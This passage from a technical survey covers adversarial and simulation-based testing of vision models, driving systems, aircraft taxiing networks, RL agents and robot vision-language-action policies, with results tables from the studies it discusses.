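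The method leaves the text encoder unchanged. In the image encoder, it replaces the large weight matrices W with W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. For a 768 × 768 matrix, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Including a small extra module after the encoder, the method trains 6.6 million of the 151 million parameters in the smallest OpenCLIP model and 11.8 million of the 428 million in the largest.

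The table shows percentage accuracy before and after tuning. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are image encoders, of which ViT-L/14 is the largest. MetaCLIP is a stronger model related to OpenCLIP.

| Test images | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1 → 59.5 | 44.2 → 61.7 | 53.2 → 69.8 | 66.4 → 75.4 |
| OOD-CV, photographs of unusual poses | 46.9 → 52.8 | 48.5 → 56.9 | 52.4 → 57.3 | 58.9 → 57.0 |
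| MIRO | 33.0 → 35.4 | 34.6 → 42.4 | 42.3 → 50.0 | 48.1 → 46.4 |
| ImageNet | 66.5 → 67.8 | 70.1 → 71.9 | 75.2 → 77.3 | 79.1 → 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 → 65.0 | 77.0 → 69.0 | 83.7 → 79.2 | 84.1 → 84.0 |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and other depictions | 61.0 → 50.3 | 64.9 → 57.0 | 74.5 → 71.3 | 81.8 → 77.0 |

OpenCLIP's gains of 17 to 22 points on ImageNet-V+ probably overstate its improvement on new objects, because the training collection includes the objects used to make ImageNet-V+. On OOD-CV and MIRO, which are better tests, OpenCLIP gained two to eight points, while the strongest model, MetaCLIP with ViT-L/14, lost about two.

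ImageNet accuracy also overstates how well the method works, because the tuning data included ImageNet's training photographs. The smallest OpenCLIP model lost almost 11 points on each of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. Ruan and colleagues report that it lost an average of only 2.6 points on five sets with unusual content or style, but an eight-point gain on one set offsets much of the loss on the others. The larger OpenCLIP model lost less.

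Choosing the worst views contributed little. With the smallest model, average accuracy on the four viewpoint tests was 42.8% before tuning, 51.5 to 51.9% after tuning to align randomly chosen views, and 52.6% after tuning to align the most distant ones. Aligning views mattered more. With ViT-L/14, training on the captions alone raised the average by 2.6 points, while the complete method raised it by 8.9.

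Ruan and colleagues also put tuned image encoders into LLaVA and tested its image descriptions. On ImageNet-V+, the share of descriptions that named the right kind of object rose from 32% to 41%. With two encoders that other researchers had trained to resist small pixel changes, the share fell to 23%, so this training made unusual views harder to recognise.

### Recent work on robots

Recent work on robots also tends to cover or correct for many views instead of searching for the worst one. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which the success rate of robot models fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera moved. It adapts the camera's view to the model without retraining. According to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025), training on many views works but takes a lot of data, so the paper tries to correct the image encoder's output instead. *View Invariant Learning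 for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) adapts navigation programs to a range of camera heights and tilts. Like Omniview-Tuning, it trains explicitly for similar outputs from different views.

### Why the gains differ so much

The most obvious difference between VIAT and the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues is the number of objects per category. A network can learn what sofas have in common from nine of them, and sharing viewpoints between the sofas reinforces this, but neither is possible with a single bus. VIAT also used better networks and a much narrower range of poses, in which the object never became tiny or left the frame. Nobody appears to have varied the number of objects while keeping everything else the same, so how much it contributed to VIAT's better results is unknown.

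The cause of the errors also matters. If ordinary photographs lack certain views, almost any renderings of those views should help, and the gain from random views roughly indicates how much was missing. For ResNet-50 in VIAT, training on random views corrected about a quarter of the attacked images, and training on views found by the search corrected another quarter, while 40% remained wrong. Some of the remaining errors may come from a slightly misplaced class boundary, like the errors on the number lists, where adding examples did not help. Others may reflect the limits of ResNet-50, since ViT-B/16 was wrong on only 17%.

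### Searching again after the repair

Omniview-Tuning's scores come from stored images, so they don't measure how the tuned models would perform against a new search. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a new search found much larger errors than testing had. The paper's Simple-PAT networks, trained on program-generated scenes, estimate which way each visible surface faces. On 65,536 test scenes, their median error was 1.7 degrees and their largest was 3.5, but a search with the evolution strategy CMA-ES found scenes with an average error of 15.4 degrees. For networks that locate the joints of a human body, the largest error in the test scenes was 97 mm, and the search found errors of 294 mm.

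If the test scenes were independent random draws, errors above 3.5 degrees probably occur in fewer than one scene in 20,000. The repaired network is therefore very reliable on randomly drawn scenes, but some of the scenes that could be drawn still cause much larger errors.

The new search can also miss scenes with a higher loss than any it finds. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* also tested SAM 3, a model that outlines objects, on simple scenes with chairs. The search was allowed a million attempts and reached a loss of 2.98, but one of the 65,536 test scenes had a loss of 3.29.

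## Searching driving simulators for violations of a safety requirement

A mistake about one camera image is dangerous on a road only if it leads the car to do something dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car whose camera takes 30 images a second travels about half a metre between images, so missing a pedestrian in one image matters little if the car detects them in the next. If it misses them for a whole second, it travels 14 m before detecting them. Other parts of the driving system can also compensate for some errors. A tracking program can carry an object's position over from earlier images, and radar may detect an obstacle that the camera missed. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) point out in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* that this tolerance is part of the design, so an attack that works on one component may have little effect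 on the whole system.

Falsification tests the whole driving loop. The simulator renders what the car's camera would show, the perception system estimates where things are, and a controller steers and brakes. The simulator then moves the car and renders the next image. The tester states a requirement for the whole run, and a search looks for starting conditions that lead the car to violate it.

### Requirements with a margin

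Testers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, which combines statements about measured quantities, such as "the distance is more than 2 m", with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program can check such a requirement because the simulator tracks the position of every object at every moment.

A yes-or-no answer would give the search little guidance, since a run in which the car narrowly misses a pedestrian and one in which it passes far away would both count as successes. The program therefore also computes a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. (The literature calls this number the robustness.) For "always stay more than 2 m from the pedestrian", with d(t) for the distance at time t,

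margin = [smallest d(t) over the run] − 2.

In an example with invented numbers, the search varies only the pedestrian's walking speed. At 1.0 m/s, the car comes within 3.1 m of the pedestrian, so the margin is 1.1 m. At 1.2 m/s, it comes within 2.4 m, and the margin falls to 0.4 m. Both runs are safe, but the smaller margin suggests trying a higher speed. At 1.4 m/s, the car comes within 1.7 m, so the margin is −0.3 m and the search has found a violation.

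The margins of longer requirements follow from a few rules.

| Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
| d is more than 2 at one moment | d − 2 |
| Not A | Minus the margin of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| Always A | The smallest margin of A over time |
| Eventually A | The largest margin of A over time |

The rule for "and" can compare quantities in different units. If the car must stay 2 m from the pedestrian and also never brake harder than 6 m/s², the margin is the smaller of two numbers, one in metres and the other in metres per second squared. Measuring the distance in centimetres could change which number is smaller, and therefore which requirement the search tries to violate, so the tester has to choose the scales carefully.

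### Where perception makes the difference

A search over whole runs must cover both the car's motion and the camera images. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) separates the two in tests of an automatic emergency brake. In its model, a car approaches a stationary vehicle, and the distance between them must always stay above zero. Radar measures the distance exactly up to 30 m, and beyond that the brake relies on an image classifier to detect obstacles. The starting speed (up to 40 mph) and starting distance (up to 60 m) are only two numbers, but the number of possible camera images has more than four million digits.

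The method works as follows:

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a crash.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong and do the same.
3. Keep the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one. Only there can the classifier's answer decide the outcome.
4. Search for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong at the distances in this region.
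5. Run the complete system on those cases to see which of them end in a crash.

For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3 on 1,000 combinations each. AlexNet often missed the car when it was in the middle of the road rather than in one of the two lanes. The table shows what happened when they ran the braking system with fairly dark pictures of this kind.

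| Starting speed and distance | Position of the car ahead | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | To one side | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | To one side | 12.41 |

Moving the car ahead sideways in the picture turned a crash into a safe stop at the same speed and distance, so the classifier's mistake caused the crash. Other mistakes were harmless. For example, the braking car still stopped with almost 10 m to spare when it started at 28 mph from 50 m away. Inception-v3 missed a car less than 5 m away, but the system relied on radar at that distance.

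The size of the negative margins doesn't measure how severe the crashes were, since a distance of −24.6 m implies that the simulated car carried on through the obstacle.

Step 3 also assumes that a start is safe with any classifier if it is safe with both the perfect classifier and the always-wrong one, so it discards such starts. But a real classifier can switch between right and wrong answers during a run, making the car brake, release the brake and brake again. This could cause a safety violation that neither extreme would produce, which is unlikely for a simple emergency brake but more plausible for a car that also steers.

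In a second test, a camera in a driving simulator sent images to a small network trained to detect cows, which was 95% accurate on its validation images. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image. Most of the network's mistakes that they tried in the simulator led the car to hit the cow.

### Covering arrays and simulated annealing

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) use a program called Sim-ATAV to search the complete loop directly. The simulated car drives down a one-way street between parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps out between two of them, crosses in front of the car and then turns back. The car's only sensor is a camera, and its simple controller brakes fully when it predicts a collision and also steers away if the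 collision is close.

Thirteen of the parameters are discrete: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. Three are continuous: the starting positions of the car and of one other vehicle, and the pedestrian's walking speed. Even with only four values for each continuous parameter, there are about 31 billion combinations.

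A covering array is a short list of tests that includes every pair of values at least once. Suppose there are three yes-or-no choices: fog, a dark car and dark clothes. Testing every combination takes eight runs, but four are enough to cover every pair: none of the three, fog with a dark car, fog with dark clothes, and a dark car with dark clothes. For the street scene, 47 runs cover all 2,562 pairs, though a failure that needs three particular values at once may not appear in any of these runs.

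Sim-ATAV then takes the most promising of the 47 runs, keeps its discrete values and adjusts the continuous ones by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve the result. It also keeps some changes that make the result worse, which helps it leave a local optimum, but it does this less often as the search goes on. After at most 50 runs, Sim-ATAV moves on to the next most promising of the original 47.

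Collisions were easy to find with such a simple controller, so Tuncali and colleagues looked for runs with a margin close to zero, in which the car barely hits or misses something. They compared three methods in 20 trials of 200 runs each. On average, covering arrays with simulated annealing came closest to zero, followed by covering arrays with random continuous values and then purely random testing. The comparison shows that the search is better at finding borderline cases in the one street scene tested, but does not show that it finds more crashes.

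In one run from the covering array, the perception system failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. Simulated annealing kept the colours, models and weather, changed the positions and the walking speed, and found a run in which the same kind of failure led to a rear-end collision. A test of single images would have counted an error in both runs without showing that only the second led to a collision.

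The 2019 version of Sim-ATAV adds lidar and radar and can check requirements on the sensors themselves. For example, the perception system may be required to classify an object correctly within a second of the object becoming visible to the lidar. A tester can then search specifically for runs in which a sensor failure leads to a collision.

### Scenic and VerifAI

A tester who places 12 cars at random will get cars that stand sideways or overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language for describing distributions over plausible scenes. Each run of a Scenic program draws a new scene. One short program places the camera car somewhere on a road and another car 20 to 40 m ahead of it and up to 10 m to either side, facing within 5 degrees of the direction of traffic. Anything the program leaves unspecified takes a default value, so a car with no other instructions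 stands on a road and faces along it. A program of about 20 lines can produce bumper-to-bumper traffic.

*Scenic* (2020) describes a later version of the language that also covers behaviour over time. In an example from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a badly parked car pulls into the lane of the car under test, which tries to avoid a collision once anything comes within a set distance. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) takes Scenic scenarios from simulation to a test track.

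VerifAI, a toolkit from the same Berkeley group, runs the search. It has four parts: a description of the scenes, a sampler that picks the next scene, a monitor that computes the margin of each run, and a table of the failures (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*). The simulator is separate, so testers can use the one they already have.

VerifAI's samplers that don't use earlier results include random sampling and the Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly. For one parameter between 0 and 1, the Halton sequence can start with 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, so the tester can stop at any time without leaving a large gap. Other samplers, such as Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy sampling, use the margins from earlier simulations to choose new points. Cross-entropy sampling works much like the evolution strategy that Hansen describes.

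VerifAI records failures in a table with a row for each failed run and a column for each scene parameter. To trace a cause, it can look for parameter values that recur across failures or for directions in parameter space along which the failures line up.

In one test, a car had to change lanes around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes 15 m from them. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the vehicle, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then started changing lanes too late and crashed.

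### TaxiNet

The most complete published use of these tools concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane on the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane is from the line and at what angle it points, and a handwritten controller then steers. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. In the first round, the Berkeley researchers did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they had no hints about where to look.

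Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. Fremont and colleagues let the plane start up to 8 m from the centreline, so they relaxed the requirement. The plane had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m and then had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. By the rules in the table, the margin is 1.5 m minus the plane's largest distance from the centreline after the first 10 seconds.

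The scenes varied in the plane's position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the plane left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Random sampling therefore found failures without an optimiser, but explaining them was harder.

Plotting the margins against each parameter showed three main problems:

- TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim, although it did well in the late morning.
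- It veered right off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along, near an intersection where another runway hides the markings.
- On clear afternoons, its performance went up and down from one hour to the next.

The afternoon failures were puzzling because the pictures were bright and TaxiNet did well at noon. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. This is better evidence of a cause than most of the pose experiments offer, because nothing else in the scene changed.

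They also repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The plane met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused all of the failures.

To repair the system, they drew new training images from Scenic programs and retrained the network, keeping the training set the same size. The specialised set contained more images from near the intersection and the start of the runway.

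| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes from the Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised set | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from varied scenes that were chosen without searching for failures. These scenes also removed the dependence on clouds and time of day. The specialised set kept the plane on the runway at the intersection, but the plane still typically strayed several metres from the line there and did worse than before on the rest of the runway.

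Adding failures to an existing training set did not help either. Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random scenes, added 20% more images to its training set, and trained it further. The success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the added images were more random scenes. It stayed at 82% with scenes that the cross-entropy sampler had identified as likely failures, and fell to 73% with scenes from the intersection, which suggests that training too much on one difficult place can make a network worse elsewhere.

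Few planes start to taxi 8 m from the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees, so the 55% figure does not estimate how often TaxiNet would have succeeded at an airport. Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, and they consider even the final failure rate of 14% far too high.

### The likeliest failure in the rain

TaxiNet failed so often that random runs were enough to find failures. When failures are rarer, a tester can use adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied it in *How Do We Fail?* to a lidar-based perception system that detects the vehicles around the car, tracks them and predicts where they will go. In such a system, a small error in detection can grow into a large error in a predicted path.

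If a_t is the disturbance at time t and p(a_t) its probability, the search tries to

maximise Σ_t log p(a_t), subject to the run ending in a failure.

In a simple demonstration, each lidar point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing. A point was therefore nine times as likely to stay as to disappear, so each extra missing point made a sequence one-ninth as likely. The search found that removing 15 points at a single moment turned the vehicle's estimated direction by almost 180 degrees. An existing attack, which deletes the points that matter most to the detector, removed 112 points and caused the detector to miss the vehicle.

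The main experiment used 123 recorded 20-second drives, all in clear weather. A physical model of rain removed some lidar points, shifted others and added reflections from drops. At each step, a tree search chose how hard it rained and which random drops fell, spending more of its simulations on promising sequences. A failure meant losing track of a vehicle, misplacing it by more than 2 m or predicting its path wrongly by more than 15 m. The table shows the share of drives in which each method found a failure.

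| Rain and type of failure | Adaptive stress testing | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm an hour, tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm an hour, tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm an hour, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

The search clearly helps in heavy rain. The difference in the last row, about 36 drives against 27, could be partly luck. The search also took 90 minutes per drive, compared with 60 for random search.

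In one drive, the rain made a vehicle in the next lane appear to turn into the car's path when it was driving straight. Delecki and colleagues say this could make a car brake needlessly. No car braked in the experiment, because a recording doesn't change with what the system does. The results therefore cover the perception system's behavior over time, but not the full loop in which the car's actions affect what it perceives next.

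### Crashes that no driver could avoid

If a search can place other vehicles anywhere, it will soon place one a metre in front of a car travelling at full speed. The resulting crash violates the safety requirement, but testers learn nothing from it about the driving system, so they need a way to exclude such runs.

One way is to restrict the starting conditions. Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021), in *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*, tested a cruise control that follows another vehicle. They excluded starts from which the car would hit the vehicle ahead even if both braked as hard as they could. If v is the speed of the car, u the speed of the vehicle ahead and b the strongest braking of both, the gap between them must be larger than

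v²/(2b) − u²/(2b).

If the car is travelling at v = 30 m/s, the vehicle ahead is travelling at u = 20 m/s, and both brake at b = 8 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop and the vehicle ahead needs 25 m, so the gap must be more than 31 m. When the search proposes a smaller gap, the program replaces the proposal with the nearest one that meets this condition. Fremont and colleagues likewise chose TaxiNet's starting positions so that the plane could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

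A tester can also write the exception into the requirement. Tuncali and colleagues' requirement applies only while the car is moving, so the car is not at fault if something runs into it after it has stopped. The general form is "if A, then B", where A describes a fair test. This means the same as "not A, or B", so its margin is either the margin of B or the negative of the margin of A, whichever is larger. Suppose A is that the pedestrian is visible for at least 2 seconds, and B is that the car always stays more than 2 m away from them. If the pedestrian appears only half a second before the car hits them, the margin of A is −1.5 and the margin of B is −2. The margin of the whole requirement is 1.5, so the run doesn't count as a violation.

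Looking for margins near zero, as Sim-ATAV does, serves the same purpose. If the car only just hits something, slightly better driving would probably have avoided it.

Each of these rules can also excuse too much. A careful driver slows down next to a row of parked vans because someone might step out, but the exception for late-appearing pedestrians would excuse a car that had not slowed down. Favrin and colleagues' inequality has the same problem because it takes the car's starting speed as given.

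In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) argue that no set of rules can settle who is to blame. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry. Whether this is the right decision depends on how much it endangers others, and people will disagree. The researchers propose counting all dangerous events and weighting each by how likely it is in ordinary traffic. An unavoidable crash still counts, but has little weight if it requires a very unusual situation.

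### Estimating the probability of a crash

This approach needs a model of ordinary traffic, so O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in videos of the I-80, a Californian motorway. They then simulated a 2 km stretch with the car under test and five other vehicles. More than 400 randomly chosen numbers set the positions, speeds and driving styles of these vehicles. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they carried on as they were.

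Ordinary random testing takes about 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε. If an event happens once in 100,000 runs, estimating its probability with a 10% relative error takes about 10 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for this. If p₀(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, a crash in situation x counts as p₀(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose an aggressive driver is present in 1% of ordinary runs and only those runs can end in a crash. The tester puts such a driver into half of 10,000 simulated runs, and 100 of them end in a crash. Each crash counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so together they count as 2, and the estimated crash probability is 2 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary runs would have produced about two crashes, too few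 for a reliable estimate.

O'Kelly and colleagues found a suitable q with the cross-entropy method. The method learned to box the car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by about 20%, and it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling. It also produced many sideswipes, because the time to collision was measured from the car's centre, which gives a smaller number when another vehicle hits the side. As with margins, the definition of danger affects which dangers the search finds.

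The table shows estimates for a car that drove by lidar, in dangerous runs per million, with their standard errors.

| Method | Threshold 0.14 s | Threshold 0.19 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million ordinary runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| 100,000 ordinary runs | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 100,000 runs with importance sampling | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,080 ± 95 |

For the rarer event, importance sampling reduced the standard error by more than a third. But the method first used 500,000 runs to learn q, and using those runs for ordinary sampling instead would have reduced the error more. The benefit was more convincing for a car that drove by camera, where learning q took only 20,000 runs.

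At 0.19 seconds, the estimate from importance sampling is about a fifth below the one from 1.3 million ordinary runs, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. O'Kelly and colleagues had tuned q to the 0.14-second threshold, so sampling from q may rarely have produced some of the milder dangerous situations. In a safety test, underestimating danger is worse than overestimating it, and nobody would have noticed this error without the ordinary runs.

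The probabilities also depend on the traffic model. The videos show how people drive around other people on one motorway, so they don't show how people would react to an automated car. Even so, engineers can use the probabilities to compare two versions of a driving system, which they could not do with a single crash. In 2019, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha applied the approach to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They describe this as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

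### The cost and realism of rendered sensor data

Rendering takes up much of the time in such tests. In O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator, runs with camera images were about 15 times slower than runs without them. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) avoid rendering by training a small network to imitate a lidar detector. The network predicts whether the detector would find an object, and where, from the object's position, speed and size and how much of it is hidden. Tests in CARLA then take a twentieth of the computation.

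The small network treats each real object separately, so it never outputs an object that isn't there, and a search that uses it can't find cases where the car brakes for phantom obstacles. It also can't reproduce errors that depend on something missing from its inputs. For example, if a similar stand-in for a camera detector didn't take colour as an input, no search using it would discover that an orange vehicle makes the detector miss traffic cones.

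The tools of 2026 are mostly designed to produce more realistic images instead. *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting for closed-loop tests of driving systems that map sensor data directly to steering and braking. These tests need realistic images, other vehicles that react, and real-time speed. Earlier simulators had to sacrifice one of these for another. *CriticalScenes* (2026) generates photorealistic versions of dangerous situations, which developers can use to adapt a driving system.

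Other recent work automates test writing. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a benchmark with several requirements per scenario, and its generator writes Scenic programs from a list of manoeuvres and positions. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts the temporal-logic formulas. A mistake in a formula would make the search look for the wrong failures, so someone still has to check that it means what the tester intended.

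*Cam2Sim* (2026) shows that rendering can determine whether a driving model fails in simulation. It turns a recording of a real drive into a CARLA scenario with the same streets and parked vehicles, and can replace CARLA's own images with images from Gaussian splatting. In one urban scenario, a driving model that steers by camera completed every run with the splatting images and consistently failed with CARLA's own. A tester with only the ordinary simulator would have recorded repeated violations caused by the look of the images rather than by anything on the street. The comparison covers one scenario and one driving model, but a tester could repeat it with little extra work for any failure that a search finds.

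## Searching simulated worlds for failures of trained agents and robots

Many robots and game-playing agents run on a policy, a single network that receives what the agent senses and outputs its next action. A search against a policy changes the starting state or layout of a simulated world to look for runs in which the agent fails, for example by falling over or never finding its goal. The requirement the agent must meet is usually simple enough to state without temporal logic.

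Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and researchers usually judge the policy by its average reward over random runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) warn that this average can hide rare catastrophes, as the ordinary score did in Shu and colleagues' example of the baby in front of the car. In an invented example, a car earns 1,000 points for a clean drive and nothing for a crash. A car that crashes once in 1,000 drives averages 999 points, and one that crashes once in 100,000 drives averages 999.99. The first car crashes 100 times as often, but its average score is only about 0.1% lower.

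Random testing can also miss failures entirely. Uesato and colleagues found that this sometimes happened even when testing used as much computation as training the agent. Guided search is also difficult, because a good agent succeeds from almost every starting condition, and those successes don't indicate where to search next.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues get around this by using existing records of runs from early in training, when the agent crashed or fell more often. They train a second network on these records to predict f(x), the probability that a run starting from x will fail. The program then draws many random starts, scores them with this predictor and runs the final agent only from the start with the highest score. The predicted probabilities are too high for the final agent, which fails much less often than its earlier versions did, but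 the program uses them only to rank the starts.

They tested this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. Random testing needed 198 times as many runs as the search to find a failure of the car, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. With a 3,100-fold reduction, a failure that random testing finds once in 100,000 runs would take the search about 32 runs to find. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the gain as minutes instead of days.

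The predictor also helps to estimate how often the agent fails, because it shows which starts importance sampling should make more common. If the same start can end well or badly, the estimate is most precise when the program draws x in proportion to

p(x) × √f(x),

where p(x) is the ordinary probability of that start. A start that is 100 times as likely to fail as another, but equally common, should therefore come up only ten times as often in the test.

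The method can miss failures that the weaker versions didn't share. For example, early versions of the car might crash on sharp bends, while the final version handles bends well but sometimes loses control on a long straight, where it has learned to drive faster. The predictor would have been trained on few crashes on straights, so it would choose bends for nearly all the tests. The search would find no failures, and the estimated failure rate would probably be too low. A tester can reduce this risk by also running some random tests.

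### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched over the layouts of 3D mazes. The agents had to find a goal from a first-person view, and on average they did as well as people. The search used no gradients. It changed the maze, ran the agent and kept the changes that lowered the agent's expected reward.

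The search found mazes in which the agents almost always failed to reach the goal. Random sampling hardly ever produced such a maze. Kohli and colleagues report that failure rates stayed high even after they simplified the mazes by removing many of the walls. This rules out the explanation that the agents failed only because the search had built very complicated mazes.

The failures also transferred to other agents, including ones with significantly different network designs. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network and more likely to be something the agents had in common, such as the mazes they trained on. We can't tell from this whether an agent failed to recognise an opening in front of it, or saw the opening but had learned to explore in a way that never took it there. The humanoid's falls are easier to interpret, because a body that topples from one particular posture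 has a problem with movement rather than vision.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

Since then, much of the work has moved to vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the basket" and output a robot arm's next small movement. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with AdvDreamer, searched for scenes that make such policies fail. It used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, and tested OpenVLA, its faster variant OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5, each fine-tuned on LIBERO. Each action has seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

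The search varies one of three things:

- **Object pose.** Three angles turn an important object to any orientation, including a cup lying on its side.
- **Lighting.** Four numbers describe a bright spot: its position (x, y), its radius σ and its intensity I. The light at a point z is I × exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2σ²), so it fades smoothly with distance from the centre.
- **Patches.** Two numbers set where an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, lies on the table. The picture itself stays the same.

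All of these numbers are continuous, so an evolution strategy can adjust them in small steps. It tries ten settings in each of 50 rounds and aims to maximise

−Σ cos(a_i, a′_i) + λ × [1 if the task fails, otherwise 0],

where a_i is the policy's action at step i in the normal scene and a′_i its action in the changed one. The cosine is 1 when the two actions point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The first part gives the search a slope to follow before anything has failed. But a robot can pick up a cup in several good ways, so a different motion isn't necessarily a worse one. The large bonus λ therefore makes real failures count most.

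The next table gives failure rates for the normal scene, for random rotations of the object, and for the rotations that the search found.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.3 / 48 / 71% | 11.6 / 53 / 79% | 20.8 / 45 / 83% | 46.3 / 77 / 98% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 / 36 / 56% | 1.7 / 38 / 64% | 3.8 / 32 / 67% | 9.3 / 62 / 82% |
| UniVLA | 11 / 17 / 98% | 3 / 68 / 98% | 5 / 31 / 58% | 10 / 82 / 98% |
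| π0.5 | 2 / 18 / 98% | 3 / 44 / 88% | 3 / 22 / 73% | 8 / 54 / 84% |

Averaged over the suites, the three kinds of change compare as follows.

| Policy | Normal scene | Pose, random → searched | Light, random → searched | Patch, random → searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56 → 83% | 38 → 63% | 33 → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42 → 68% | 26 → 48% | 21 → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5 → 88% | 12.5 → 34.5% | 14.3 → 63.8% |
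| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35 → 86% | 5 → 12% | 12 → 46% |

π0.5 has the lowest failure rate in normal scenes and holds up best when the light changes, yet rotated objects defeat it about as often as the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors build up over the longer tasks in the Long suite. That suite does have the highest failure rates for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, but OpenVLA already failed on almost half of its tasks in normal scenes, and π0.5 did worse on Spatial than on Long once the search had chosen the rotation.

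The worst cases for π0.5 occupy a small part of the search space. On the Spatial suite, it failed 98% of the time with rotations drawn from the distribution the search found. When Liu and colleagues made this distribution ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. For patches, it fell from 75% to 17%, also the same as for random ones.

Training π0.5 on the scenes the search found lowered its average worst-case failure rate from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotated objects, from 45.5% to 24.3% for patches, and from 12.3% to 6.3% for lighting. Its failure rate in normal scenes rose only from 4% to 5%.

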